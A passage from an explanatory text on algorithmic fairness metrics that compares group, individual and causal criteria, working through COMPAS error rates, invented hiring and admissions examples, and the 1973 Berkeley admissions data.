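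Statistical parity conflicts with the other families too. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, a score that satisfies both independence and separation carries no information about the label, and no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency. The first result is easy to check for a yes-or-no prediction. A model with a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups accepts 45% of a group with a base rate of 0.5, but only 35% of a group with a base rate of 0.3. The acceptance rates would match only if the model accepted qualified and unqualified people equally often.

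### Pairs that can hold together

These theorems rule out strict combinations, but many pairs of weaker conditions are compatible. The table uses two hypothetical groups of 100 applicants, with 60 qualified people in group a and 40 in group b. Each row shows a different set of decisions, and each cell gives the number for group a first, then group b.

| Equal in both groups | Acceptance rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
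|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate and precision | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.375, 0.167 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| True and false positive rates | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.82, 0.67 |
| True positive rate and acceptance | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.125, 0.333 | 0.90, 0.60 |
| Precision and acceptance | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.167 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Precision and false positive rate | 0.30, 0.45 | 0.33, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.67, 0.67 |

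In the first row, group a has 45 true positives, 15 false positives, 15 false negatives and 25 true negatives, and group b has 30, 10, 10 and 50. Qualified applicants are equally likely to be accepted in either group, and accepted applicants are equally likely to be qualified. But an unqualified applicant is more than twice as likely to be accepted in group a as in group b. Many people would tolerate that difference for a scholarship. If a positive prediction meant detention, harmless people in group a would be detained at more than twice the rate of those in group b.

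*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that fits the third row. A school that offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing may want to select privileged and underprivileged pupils at the same rate, and to miss the same share of pupils who need help in each group. *Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) systematically worked out which of six common group measures can be satisfied together. It found twelve combinations to which no further measure can be added, seven pairs and five triples.

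Some compatible pairs of metrics have serious drawbacks. In the last row, group a has more qualified applicants but gets fewer acceptances. Chouldechova found the same problem with COMPAS, where holding precision equal and lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants would raise Black defendants' false negative rate from 28% to around 70%.

Chouldechova recommends judging the options by the prediction's consequences. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence. With the COMPAS error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average 12 × (0.45 − 0.23) = 2.6 months more than their white counterparts. Among those who would reoffend, Black defendants would serve 12 × (0.48 − 0.28) = 2.4 months more. Equalizing only one of the two error rates could widen the gap in the other, so Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better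 to equalize both and let precision differ. Courts could do this by using a different cut-off for each group. Her argument applies to ratings that lead to penalties, not to those that lead to support.

### When nearly equal is enough

Few organisations need exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting their three conditions only if the base rates are close or the predictions are close to perfect. But the base rates can still differ considerably. If two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, and both have a precision of 0.75 and a false negative rate of 0.5, their false positive rates are 0.167 and 0.111. If precision in the second group drops to 0.72, its false positive rate rises to 0.130, and none of these three metrics differs between the groups by more than four percentage points.

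Bell and colleagues tested whether false positive rates, false negative rates and precision could each be kept within five percentage points across groups. They found many ways to do this when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by up to 20. It was easier when base rates were near 50%. They then examined 32 pairings of an outcome with a protected attribute in five real datasets, looking for a set of people whose selection would satisfy all three conditions. Such a set existed for all but three pairings.

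This result is weaker than it sounds, because the search used the recorded outcomes. It shows that a suitable set of people exists, but a real model would have to select them before their outcomes are known. The tolerance is also easy to meet when a programme selects few people. In one dataset, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had diabetes, yet suitable selections existed if they covered only 5% to 10% of patients. At that size, nearly all patients with diabetes go unselected in both groups, so both false negative rates are close to 1 and can differ very little.

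*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a trained model's predictions to come as close as possible to satisfying statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once. In the paper's experiments, all three improved with little loss of performance.

Small gaps between groups don't prove that a system is good. A court could shrink the COMPAS gaps by ignoring a random 35% of Black defendants' high-risk ratings. Precision for Black defendants would stay at 63%, their false positive rate would fall to 29%, and their false negative rate would rise to 53%. All three figures would be within about six percentage points of those for white defendants. But the court would be discarding information, and it could treat two defendants with identical records differently by chance. Anyone who reports near-equality should therefore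 also report how much accuracy was lost to achieve it.

### Measuring the trade-off

A trade-off frontier shows the best value of one goal that is achievable for each value of another. Matsui Smola and Smola derived one for fairness and predictive power. For yes-or-no predictions it has a simple form:

acceptance gap + error gap ≥ base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

The error gap is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). TPR − FPR measures how well the model separates positives from negatives. The more the groups' base rates differ, the more inequality between groups a useful model must have.

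The COMPAS total is far above this limit. COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants as high risk, a gap of 0.24. Adding the error gap of 0.21 gives a total of 0.45, while the minimum is only 0.035 (the base-rate gap of 0.12 multiplied by a separation of 0.29). If both groups had the white defendants' error rates, the gap in high-risk ratings would shrink from 24 points to 3.5. But precision would then be 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which would violate Northpointe's criterion. The formula doesn't include that violation because it covers only the independence and separation criteria.

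Matsui Smola and Smola tested their bound on COMPAS and two sets of income data. Separate, partly randomized thresholds for each group reached the bound over much of its range. Three popular methods that try to remove group information from the data mostly fell well short of it, losing more predictive power than necessary.

Their paper takes its name from a broader theorem. Under this theorem, if the data of two groups differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of group tests and still fail another. This is a good reason not to treat passing a list of tests as proof that a model is fair. But a failed test may not matter, because the theorem also covers tests that match nobody's idea of fairness.

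Wilms and Heitz studied the trade-off between a decision maker's benefit and a single fairness score. They proved that the best decision rules always apply a threshold to each group's probabilities, even when they involve cherry-picking. The frontier of best possible trade-offs depends on the population and the values assigned to each outcome, not on the technique used to produce the model. An organisation can therefore estimate it before building anything, and a critic can use it to check whether a fairer system would have served the organisation equally well. The frontier cannot be used to settle a conflict between two fairness scores because it includes only one.

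### Is one criterion more important?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the conflict is less serious than it seems because most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagined two rooms of people, where each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads. A predictor uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above one half. It ignores which room the person is in, so it seems perfectly fair.

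Suppose that everyone in two rooms flips a coin, and a predictor scores each person by their coin's true chance of heads, predicting heads when the score is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 0.6 chance and 10 have coins with a 0.4 chance. The base rates are equal, since each room should produce ten heads. Yet the expected false positive rate is 0.3 in room A and 0.4 in room B, the false negative rate is 0.1 in A and 0.4 in B, and precision is 0.75 in A and 0.6 in B. Of the standard group criteria, the predictor satisfies only calibration, because its scores match the true chances in both rooms. Hedden concluded that calibration is the only one of these criteria that could be a requirement for every fair predictor.

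In *People Are Not Coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues replied that the example leaves out what makes real predictions contentious. Each coin's chance of landing heads is a property of that coin, whereas a risk score judges a person by how similar people behaved. Fairness may require more of predictions based on other people's behavior. Loi and Heitz (2022) disputed calibration's special status, arguing that violating it is discriminatory only in some uses.

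Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair. But it does not show that they are harmless in a system like COMPAS, where the developers chose which facts about people to use and nobody knows a defendant's true chance of reoffending.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel reached a similar conclusion using statistics in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). A group's error rates depend on its whole distribution of risk, as with the professional and amateur thieves, so they are affected by people far from the threshold, whose treatment is not in doubt. This can make error rates misleading. In the COMPAS data, if the police had arrested another 1,000 Black people who were rated low-risk and did not reoffend, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 29%. Nobody would have been better off, and 1,000 more people would have had an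 arrest record.

Corbett-Davies and Goel preferred to estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. They also warned that calibration is a weak safeguard. For example, a lender could score applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and payment history. The scores could be calibrated for every ethnic group even though the lender would refuse every reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood.

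Neither kind of metric is enough to show that a system is fair or unfair. A gap in error rates is a reason to examine the risk distributions and the data behind them. If accurate risk estimates explain the gap, it may not reflect a flaw in the model, but the people the model wrongly rates as dangerous are still harmed, and they come disproportionately from one group.

### Changing the decision

Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) argues that the dilemma arises from looking at a decision in isolation. If one group has a higher base rate because of past oppression, no choice of metric addresses that cause. Green proposes asking what produces the difference between the groups, and whether the decision should have such serious consequences.

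In Chouldechova's sentencing example, the average extra penalty for Black defendants is the gap in error rates multiplied by the difference between the harsh and lenient sentences. Cutting that difference from 12 months to one reduces the average disparity among non-reoffenders from 2.6 months to about a week, even if the error rates stay the same. The choice of metric would matter much less in a court that released most defendants.

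Answering the first question may also show that the base rates are partly wrong. In the figures Chouldechova used, American police solved only 46% of reported violent crimes and 19% of reported property crimes. Unequal policing could therefore account for part of the conflict between the metrics.

Green's approach requires more of an organisation than choosing a metric does, and the people who build a model rarely have the power to change bail law or policing. They can still report how large the conflict is and who bears the errors under each option, so that the officials who have that power can decide whether to use the model at all.

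## Choosing between group and individual fairness

Group metrics compare averages, so they offer meaningful guarantees only to the "average" member of a group (Carey and Wu, *The Fairness Field Guide*, 2022). A system can satisfy them and still treat some people badly. An individual metric covers every person, but someone must first decide how similar any two people are, which is hard to do well.

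### What group averages hide

Makhlouf and colleagues give a made-up example of five women and five men in which a model has the same acceptance rate, error rates and precision for both groups. The model still rejects a qualified woman with education 12 and experience 8, and accepts two unqualified women with education 8 and experience 2.

Statistical parity also allows the careless quota described earlier, in which an employer chooses the men carefully and the women at random. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that know auditors count the minority candidates they interview, so they invite enough of them but take less care to invite the strongest. An employer can also choose badly from one group out of ignorance. If the most talented students in one group go into engineering and those in another go into finance, an employer that recruits economists from both will miss the most talented members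 of the first group.

Equal opportunity would expose the random selection, because the employer would accept a smaller share of the qualified women than of the qualified men. But that requires a reliable label, and it only helps if the auditor compares the right groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagined a population divided equally by race and sex, with these acceptance rates:

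| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can show no gap in separate audits by race and by sex, yet reject every Black woman. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. Fairness gerrymandering can be unintentional. Intersectionality is the wider term for disadvantage that arises from a combination of traits.

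### Checking many subgroups

One remedy is to check every combination of protected attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes produce about 262,000 combinations. Results for small groups are also unstable. Among the twelve job applicants from earlier sections, the model accepts one of three married women, one of three married men, one of two single women and three of four single men. The difference in acceptance rates between men and women occurs entirely among single applicants, but accepting one more single woman would reverse it.

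Nor can an auditor demand equality for every conceivable subgroup. The people a model gets wrong are themselves a subgroup, and its error rate for them is 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore choose a family of subgroups in advance, defined by fairly simple rules about protected attributes. For statistical parity, every subgroup in the family must satisfy

(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

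where γ is the tolerance. To look for violations, an auditor can train a second model to predict from protected attributes alone who gets accepted. If it succeeds, the people it picks out are a subgroup with an unusual acceptance rate. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is too slow to guarantee an answer in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice. They also built a training method in which a "learner" proposes models and an "auditor" keeps finding the worst-treated subgroup. On a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, it roughly equalized false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups while the models remained useful.

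Multiplying each gap by the subgroup's share of the population prevents tiny groups from dominating the audit, but it also gives them less protection. A 50-percentage-point gap for 1% of the population counts the same as a two-point gap for 25% of it. Anyone who uses this method should also report the unweighted gaps for small groups.

Subgroup audits still seem worth the effort. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites 2019 experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often satisfied the test for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps in intersecting subgroups.

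The metric still compares averages, no matter how finely the subgroups are divided. In another example from Makhlouf and colleagues, two women and two men have identical records apart from sex, and the model accepts one woman and one man. The acceptance rates for women and men are equal, but each rejected applicant has the same record as an accepted applicant of the other sex.

### Similar treatment for similar people

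Dwork and colleagues proposed a condition that addresses this complaint, D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y). For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between two people's chances of acceptance. If the distance d between them is 0.05, their chances may differ by at most five percentage points. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, so the decision maker looks among the rules that satisfy it for the one that best serves its own goals.

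Makhlouf and colleagues suggest a simple distance for job applicants. It is the average of the differences in education and experience, each divided by the largest such difference in the data. Among the twelve applicants, eight pairs have the same education and experience, so their distance is zero. If the model's scores are the chances of acceptance, five of these pairs violate the condition. In one of them, Female 4 scores 0.2 and Male 1 scores 0.8. The condition doesn't use the label, so Female 4 has a valid complaint under it even though the employer had rejected her too.

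Someone who claims a violation of individual fairness needs only one other person's record to prove it. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argued in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (2025) that any failure of an individual definition should produce finite evidence of this kind. In practice, the person would also need both scores, because the two decisions alone do not reveal the probabilities behind them.

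The condition limits how far apart two people's chances can be, but not who gets the better chance. Female 1 has less education and less experience than Female 4, yet she scores 0.5 and Female 4 scores 0.2. The distance between them is (3/5 + 1/8)/2 = 0.36, so a gap of 0.3 is allowed. If experience had three times the weight of education, the distance would be 0.24 and the gap would be too large. Some researchers instead require that a less qualified person never have a better chance than a more qualified one. This rule does restrict who can get the better chance, but it relies on a measure of merit that may itself reflect discrimination.

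### A conflict that comes mostly from a threshold

Makhlouf and colleagues use six more invented applicants to show that individual fairness and statistical parity can conflict.

| | Woman A | Woman B | Woman C | Man A | Man B | Man C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.6 | Reject | Hire | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire |

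They report that the example satisfies the condition of Dwork and colleagues, but that the employer hires one woman in three and all three men. Both statements are true, but the first describes a rule that gives each person a chance of being hired, and the second describes a rule that makes definite decisions, which does not satisfy the condition. Woman A and Man C are only 0.05 apart, yet under the second rule he is certain to get the job and she is certain not to. Eight of the fifteen pairs get opposite results, though none of these eight pairs is more than 0.30 apart.

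To satisfy the condition, the employer would have to hold a lottery with the chances in the table. The average chance would then be 0.64 for women and 0.69 for men, so the gap would be five percentage points instead of 67. Most of the conflict therefore comes from the threshold. Any sharp cut-off, such as a minimum driving age, has the same problem because it separates people who are nearly alike.

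Even the lottery fails for some pairs if chances are compared by simple subtraction. It passes when they are compared using the Hellinger distance, as Makhlouf and colleagues do. That formula gives a distance of 0.17 between chances of 0.58 and 0.80. Subtraction gives 0.22, slightly more than the distance of 0.21 between Woman A and Woman B. Six pairs fail when chances are subtracted, though none by more than 0.03.

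The gap under the lottery is small because each woman can be paired with a similar man. Pairing Woman A with Man C, Woman B with Man B, and Woman C with Man A gives distances of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.10, which average 0.053. If no pair's chances differ by more than their distance, the group averages cannot differ by more than 0.053. Dwork and colleagues proved a general version of this result, in which the largest gap in acceptance rates that their condition allows equals the average distance within pairs under the closest possible pairing. When two groups have similar members, individual fairness therefore also keeps the groups close to statistical parity.

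When groups differ greatly, treating similar people alike does not ensure similar outcomes across the groups. Dwork and colleagues imagine a lender that shows one advertisement to people with good credit and another, with worse terms, to people with poor credit. In their example, 90% of a minority group has poor credit, compared with 10% of the majority. If the lender replaced the second advertisement with a hostile message, it would still treat people with similar credit identically, but it would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. A group metric would reveal this disparity.

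### Where the similarity measure comes from

The distances in these examples were given, but in practice finding them is the main obstacle to using individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or civil rights organisation to propose a measure, which would be public and open to revision. Some measures already exist, such as credit scores. Dwork and colleagues thought machine learning could help to compare people within a group, but that comparing people across groups might need human insight, since the same record can mean different things in different groups.

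Experts cannot rate the similarity of every pair of people. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes that a panel rate a small sample of pairs instead. No sample can guarantee individual fairness for all the other pairs, so the paper offers a weaker guarantee. Other researchers derive distances from the data, for example by clustering people with similar records. The clusters will reflect any discrimination that shaped the records.

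Whoever chooses the features can also weaken the test. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) proves that an organisation can gerrymander individual fairness when a system predicts scores, and argues that individual fairness is a very weak condition for some choices of features and distance. For instance, a distance that counts many irrelevant details puts everyone far apart, so the condition allows almost anything.

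*Metric-Fair Prompting* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find pairs of similar medical exam questions. It gave each pair to a language model and told the model to treat similar cases consistently. Accuracy rose from 68% to 84%. The study measured only correct answers, so this gain does not show that the model treated people more fairly. The instructions also changed several things at once, so the gain may not come from the request for consistency. Cases with similar wording can differ in ways that matter for the decision. In one pair, the model's output stated that the patients differed only in age, although one had had surgery five days earlier and the other two weeks earlier.

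Human judges have biases, and Fleisher (2021) notes in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that averaging many judgements removes random errors but not shared ones. If most judges undervalue women's experience, a larger panel will reproduce that bias more precisely. He recommends checking any measure learned from human judgements against group metrics, which can reveal a bias that isn't obvious in any single comparison.

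### Why similarity cannot define fairness

Fleisher's more basic objection is that nobody can build the measure without first deciding what is fair. He compares two universities. One has a record of favouring white applicants, and its model learns to do the same. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores because they have had less access to test preparation and the test may be biased. Each university could define a measure that takes race into account and under which its decisions satisfy the condition. Only a moral judgement distinguishes the two cases. This is a strong argument against treating the condition as a definition of fairness, though the condition can still be useful for applying judgements that people have already made.

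Fleisher's argument about values that have no common scale is less convincing. He imagines an admissions committee that cannot choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then raises her test score by 20 points, and the committee still cannot choose. If its indecision means that the two are equally far from an ideal student, Bridget's distance must equal both Claire's old distance and her new one. But Claire has improved, so her new distance must be smaller. Fleisher concludes from this contradiction that no numerical distance can represent such choices accurately.

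But the committee may be undecided only because it considers 20 points too small to matter. The condition also only limits how differently two people can be treated. If nobody can say how similar Bridget and Claire are, the committee can assign them a distance large enough that the condition allows any difference in treatment. That weakens the protection, but the condition can still be useful for clearer pairs.

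Fleisher also describes a college that rejects everyone. It treats similar applicants alike, yet those who could have succeeded have a fair complaint. He recommends using individual and group metrics together, but that would not solve this problem, because the college also satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds. An auditor has to look at the rates themselves as well as the differences between groups. In another example, a court's software adds the same large amount to everyone's risk score. A check for well-calibration would detect this, because the scores would no longer match how often people reoffend.

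### Two beliefs about the data

Friedler and colleagues define a fair rule as one that gives similar outcomes to people who are similar in the qualities the decision should depend on. An algorithm can use only measured proxies for those qualities, so what this definition can guarantee depends on which of the two beliefs described earlier is true.

Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, measured distances between people are close to the true distances. Suppose measurement changes no distance by more than 0.01. Two applicants who are truly 0.05 apart are then at most 0.06 apart in the measurements, so a rule that satisfies the condition on the measurements keeps their chances within six percentage points of each other. Without the assumption, two equally able applicants could have very different measurements, and the same rule could treat them very differently.

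The belief that "we're all equal" despite measured differences supports statistical parity. But statistical parity doesn't specify which members of a group to accept, so it doesn't protect against careless selection.

Neither belief is a safe default. Both were false for the health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because medical costs did not accurately reflect patients' needs and the groups were not equally healthy.

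### Is there a conflict of principle?

Reuben Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that group and individual fairness metrics express the same moral concerns. Individual fairness seems to rest on consistency, the idea that like cases deserve like treatment. Group fairness seems to rest on egalitarianism, in particular the idea that people should not suffer for circumstances outside their control. But consistency doesn't determine which cases are alike, so someone who wants to remove the effects of bad luck can do so when deciding who counts as similar.

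| Belief about the gap between groups | Individual metric | Group metric |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices caused it | Similarity on the raw features | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures caused it | Similarity after adjusting for group | Statistical parity |

In an example from Binns, a college concludes that adversity lowers the admissions test scores of group A's members by an average of 100 points. It can then treat an applicant from group A with 1500 points as similar to one from group B with 1600. The applicant from group B can call this inconsistent only if he disputes the college's conclusion about adversity. Binns says that similarity based on raw scores conflicts with statistical parity because the two rest on different assumptions about the world.

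He is right that the principles need not conflict, but two metrics in the same row of the table can still disagree. Suppose three applicants from group A score 1150, 1250 and 1500, and three from group B score 1300, 1400 and 1500. The average gap is 100 points, so the college adds 100 to each score in group A. It then gives applicants a chance of admission that rises steadily from 0% at an adjusted score of 1350 to 100% at 1450. People with similar adjusted scores get similar chances, yet the average chance is 33% in group A and 50% in group B. The averages differ because the adjustment equalised the groups' average scores but not how the scores are spread.

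The metrics also handle mixed causes differently. If the college thinks that half of the gap is unjust, it can add 50 points, whereas statistical parity treats the whole gap as unjust. But adding the same number to everyone in a group ignores differences in what its members faced. For example, a wealthy member of group A gets the full adjustment, while a poor member of group B gets nothing. An applicant could accept the college's belief about the groups and still object to applying it to a particular rival.

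Binns acknowledges that an individual metric does not fully treat people as individuals. It requires people with the same recorded features to be treated alike, so it still generalises about groups, though very narrow ones. When someone's case depends on facts outside the record, a person with the authority to consider those facts needs to review it.

### When to use each

A group metric is the better starting point when a system makes many decisions and the worry is a pattern across them, especially if nobody can defend a measure of how similar two people are. The auditor needs to know only people's groups and, for some metrics, their outcomes. If several protected attributes are available, the audit should include each combination of them that has enough people to give a stable rate.

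An individual metric works best when decisions depend on a few features that nearly everyone accepts as relevant. Where many people have identical records, as in admissions based on test scores and a few categories, Makhlouf and colleagues suggest comparing those people directly, which requires no elaborate distance measure. They also recommend individual metrics where an organisation might manipulate group averages, but warn against them when the features themselves are biased. If the size of the bias is reasonably well known, one alternative is to adjust the features.

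Using both metrics makes sense when the stakes are high and a defensible distance exists, because each can expose failures that the other misses. Random selection of women fails the individual test, and the lender's hostile advertisement fails the group test. If the two tests disagree, the auditor should find out why before trying to balance them. The cause may be a sharp threshold, as with the six applicants, or a distance based on distorted measurements. If the groups really differ in what matters for the decision, the organisation has to use its own judgement about whether to compensate for the difference, because neither metric can settle that question.

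## Choosing between observational and causal metrics

Two universities can have the same gap between men's and women's admission rates for different reasons. At one, the committee marks women down, while at the other, women apply more often to departments with few places. An observational metric such as statistical parity gives the same result for both universities, but a causal metric can distinguish between the two cases. However, the records alone rarely determine which causal assumptions to use.

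### Seeing, doing and imagining

In a causal graph, a mediator is a variable on the path between a cause and its effect. For example, department choice is a mediator if an applicant's sex affects it and it affects admission. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Comparing people with the same value of a confounder removes a distortion from the estimated effect, but doing the same with a mediator removes part of the effect itself.

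Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate the three levels of Pearl's ladder with an invented system that decides which teachers to fire. A teacher suspects that the system penalizes teachers who start the year with a weak class. Half the schools are in high-income neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes are strong, and half are in low-income neighbourhoods, where 80% are weak. The table gives the share of teachers the system fires.

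| | Weak class | Strong class |
|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 25% | 6.75% |
| Low-income neighbourhood | 1% | 2% |

The system looks fair in observational data because it fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of teachers with strong classes. Most teachers with weak classes work in low-income neighbourhoods, so their overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8%. The rate for teachers with strong classes is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6.75% = 5.8%.

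The next level concerns interventions, written do(A = a), which set a variable directly, regardless of what would normally determine it. The system would fire 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 25% = 13% of teachers if every teacher got a weak class, and 4.4% if every teacher got a strong one.

Counterfactuals are at the top level of the causal hierarchy. The system fired 5.8% of the teachers who had strong classes. If those same teachers had been given weak classes, it would have fired 20.2% of them (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 25%), because 80% of them work where a teacher with a weak class has a 25% chance of being fired.

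Conditional statistical parity is based only on correlations, but it would reveal this bias if the auditor compared teachers within each neighbourhood. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that any such metric would miss it. But the auditor needs a causal reason to choose neighbourhood for the comparison, namely that it is a confounder.

### One gap, two verdicts

Suppose Department X admits 60% of its applicants and Department Y admits 20%, regardless of sex, and most men apply to X while most women apply to Y.

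| | Apply to X | X admits | Apply to Y | Y admits | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 80 | 48 | 20 | 4 | 52% |
| 100 women | 20 | 12 | 80 | 16 | 28% |

Assume for now that sex affects department choice, department affects admission, and there are no confounders. Let Ŷ(w) be the decision an applicant would get as a woman, and Ŷ(m) the decision the same applicant would get as a man. The total effect compares a world in which every applicant is a woman with one in which every applicant is a man:

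P(Ŷ(w) = 1) − P(Ŷ(m) = 1) = 0.28 − 0.52 = −0.24

The effect of treatment on the treated, a name borrowed from medicine, makes the same comparison only for people who really are in one group, here the women:

P(Ŷ(w) = 1 | A = w) − P(Ŷ(m) = 1 | A = w)

This is also −0.24 here, but the two measures can differ. In another invented example, Makhlouf and colleagues list 24 job applicants and what would have happened to each as the other sex. Being a woman raises the chance of being hired by 1/8 over all 24, by 1/12 among the women and by 1/6 among the men. But one of the women was rejected and would have been hired as a man, which can't be seen from any of these averages.

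Direct and indirect effects divide the total effect by route. Let D(m) be the department an applicant would choose as a man, and D(w) the one the same applicant would choose as a woman. The natural direct effect changes the applicant's sex but leaves the department as it would be for a man:

P(Ŷ(w, D(m)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(m) = 1) = 0.52 − 0.52 = 0

The natural indirect effect changes only the department:

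P(Ŷ(m, D(w)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(m) = 1) = 0.28 − 0.52 = −0.24

Department choice therefore mediates the whole gap. When there are several mediators, a path-specific effect measures only the effect along the routes that someone has judged unfair. For example, an employer might accept an effect of sex that runs through education but not one through hobbies.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposed two definitions that depend on judgements about which effects of a protected attribute are acceptable. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute affects in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if any causal path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. A proxy is a variable that the protected attribute affects and that should not influence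 the decision, such as a person's name. A decision is free of proxy discrimination if intervening to change the proxy would not change the probability of any outcome. If a path contains neither a resolving variable nor a proxy, only the first definition counts it as discriminatory.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed counterfactual fairness, which covers every individual. The table applies all these definitions to the university.

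| Definition | Condition | Result | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No total effect | Equal admission rates if all applicants were women or all were men | Fails | A graph and an identifiable intervention |
| No effect of treatment on the treated | The women would have had the same admission rate as men | Fails | A graph and an identifiable counterfactual |
| No natural direct effect | Changing sex but not department leaves the rate the same | Passes | A graph and an identifiable counterfactual |
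| No unresolved discrimination | Sex affects admission only through resolving variables | Passes if department is resolving | A graph with resolving variables marked |
| No proxy discrimination | Setting a proxy to another value changes nothing | Fails if department is a proxy | A graph with proxies marked and an identifiable intervention |
| Counterfactual fairness | Each applicant would have had the same chance as the other sex | Fails | Usually a full causal model |

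The verdict depends on whether it is legitimate for sex to affect admission through department choice. One can argue that it is, because applicants choose for themselves and each department treats men and women alike. But schools may have steered girls away from the subjects that X teaches, or X may have a reputation for treating women badly. The answer can also depend on whose conduct is being judged. Y's committee did nothing wrong by filling its few places without regard to sex, but the university decided how many places to fund in each department.

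Individual departments can be unfair even when the natural direct effect is zero. Suppose department X admits 60% of men and 40% of women, while department Y admits 20% of men and 25% of women. If 20% of applicants choose X and 80% choose Y, as women do, the effects cancel: 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 5 = 0 percentage points. If 80% choose X and 20% choose Y, as men do, the direct effect is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 5 = −15 points. An auditor should therefore also report the controlled direct effect, the effect of changing sex within each department separately.

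### How demanding each definition is

A causal quantity is identifiable if every causal model that fits the graph and the available data gives it the same value. Hidden confounders are the usual reason a quantity isn't identifiable.

Makhlouf and colleagues rank fairness definitions by how easy they are to apply. "No unresolved discrimination" is among the easiest, halfway between observation and intervention, because checking it requires only a graph. The total effect and "no proxy discrimination" are at the level of intervention, and auditors can always calculate them from records if there are no hidden confounders. The same is true of the effect of treatment on the treated and the natural direct and indirect effects, although these are counterfactual.

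Counterfactual fairness is harder to identify because, even without hidden confounders, the features used to describe each person must include no mediators. Department choice is a mediator, so two models of the same university can fit the same records but differ on what individuals would have chosen. In one model, the 20 women who chose X would also have chosen it as men, and 60 of the 80 who chose Y would have chosen X instead. Those 60 women have worse chances than they would have had as men. In the other model, what people choose as women is unrelated to what they would choose as men. As men, 64 of the women would have moved from Y to X and four from X to Y, so 64 are worse off as women and four are better off. The university fails counterfactual fairness under both models, but the records can't establish how many women it disadvantages, or which ones.

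The low rank of "no unresolved discrimination" can also be misleading, because the definition is easy to check only for someone who already has the right causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that even when people agree on the resolving variables, no observational criterion can always determine whether a model meets the definition. Two graphs can produce exactly the same data when only one of them has unresolved discrimination.

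### What the Berkeley records can establish

The invented university resembles the University of California, Berkeley, whose graduate school admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women in autumn 1973. Peter Bickel and two colleagues reported in 1975 that the rates did not differ significantly within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. The researchers attributed the gap to wider social biases and found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committee. The case became a standard example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within groups.

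Department choice at Berkeley was a mediator between sex and admission. It could not have been a common cause of both, because choosing a department does not change an applicant's sex. But Makhlouf and colleagues, analysing data on 4,526 of the applicants, list department both as a mediator and as a covariate to adjust for when estimating the total effect. The raw gap in admission rates is 14 percentage points against women. Their estimates of the total effect are zero or slightly in women's favour, and they take this as confirmation of the paradox.

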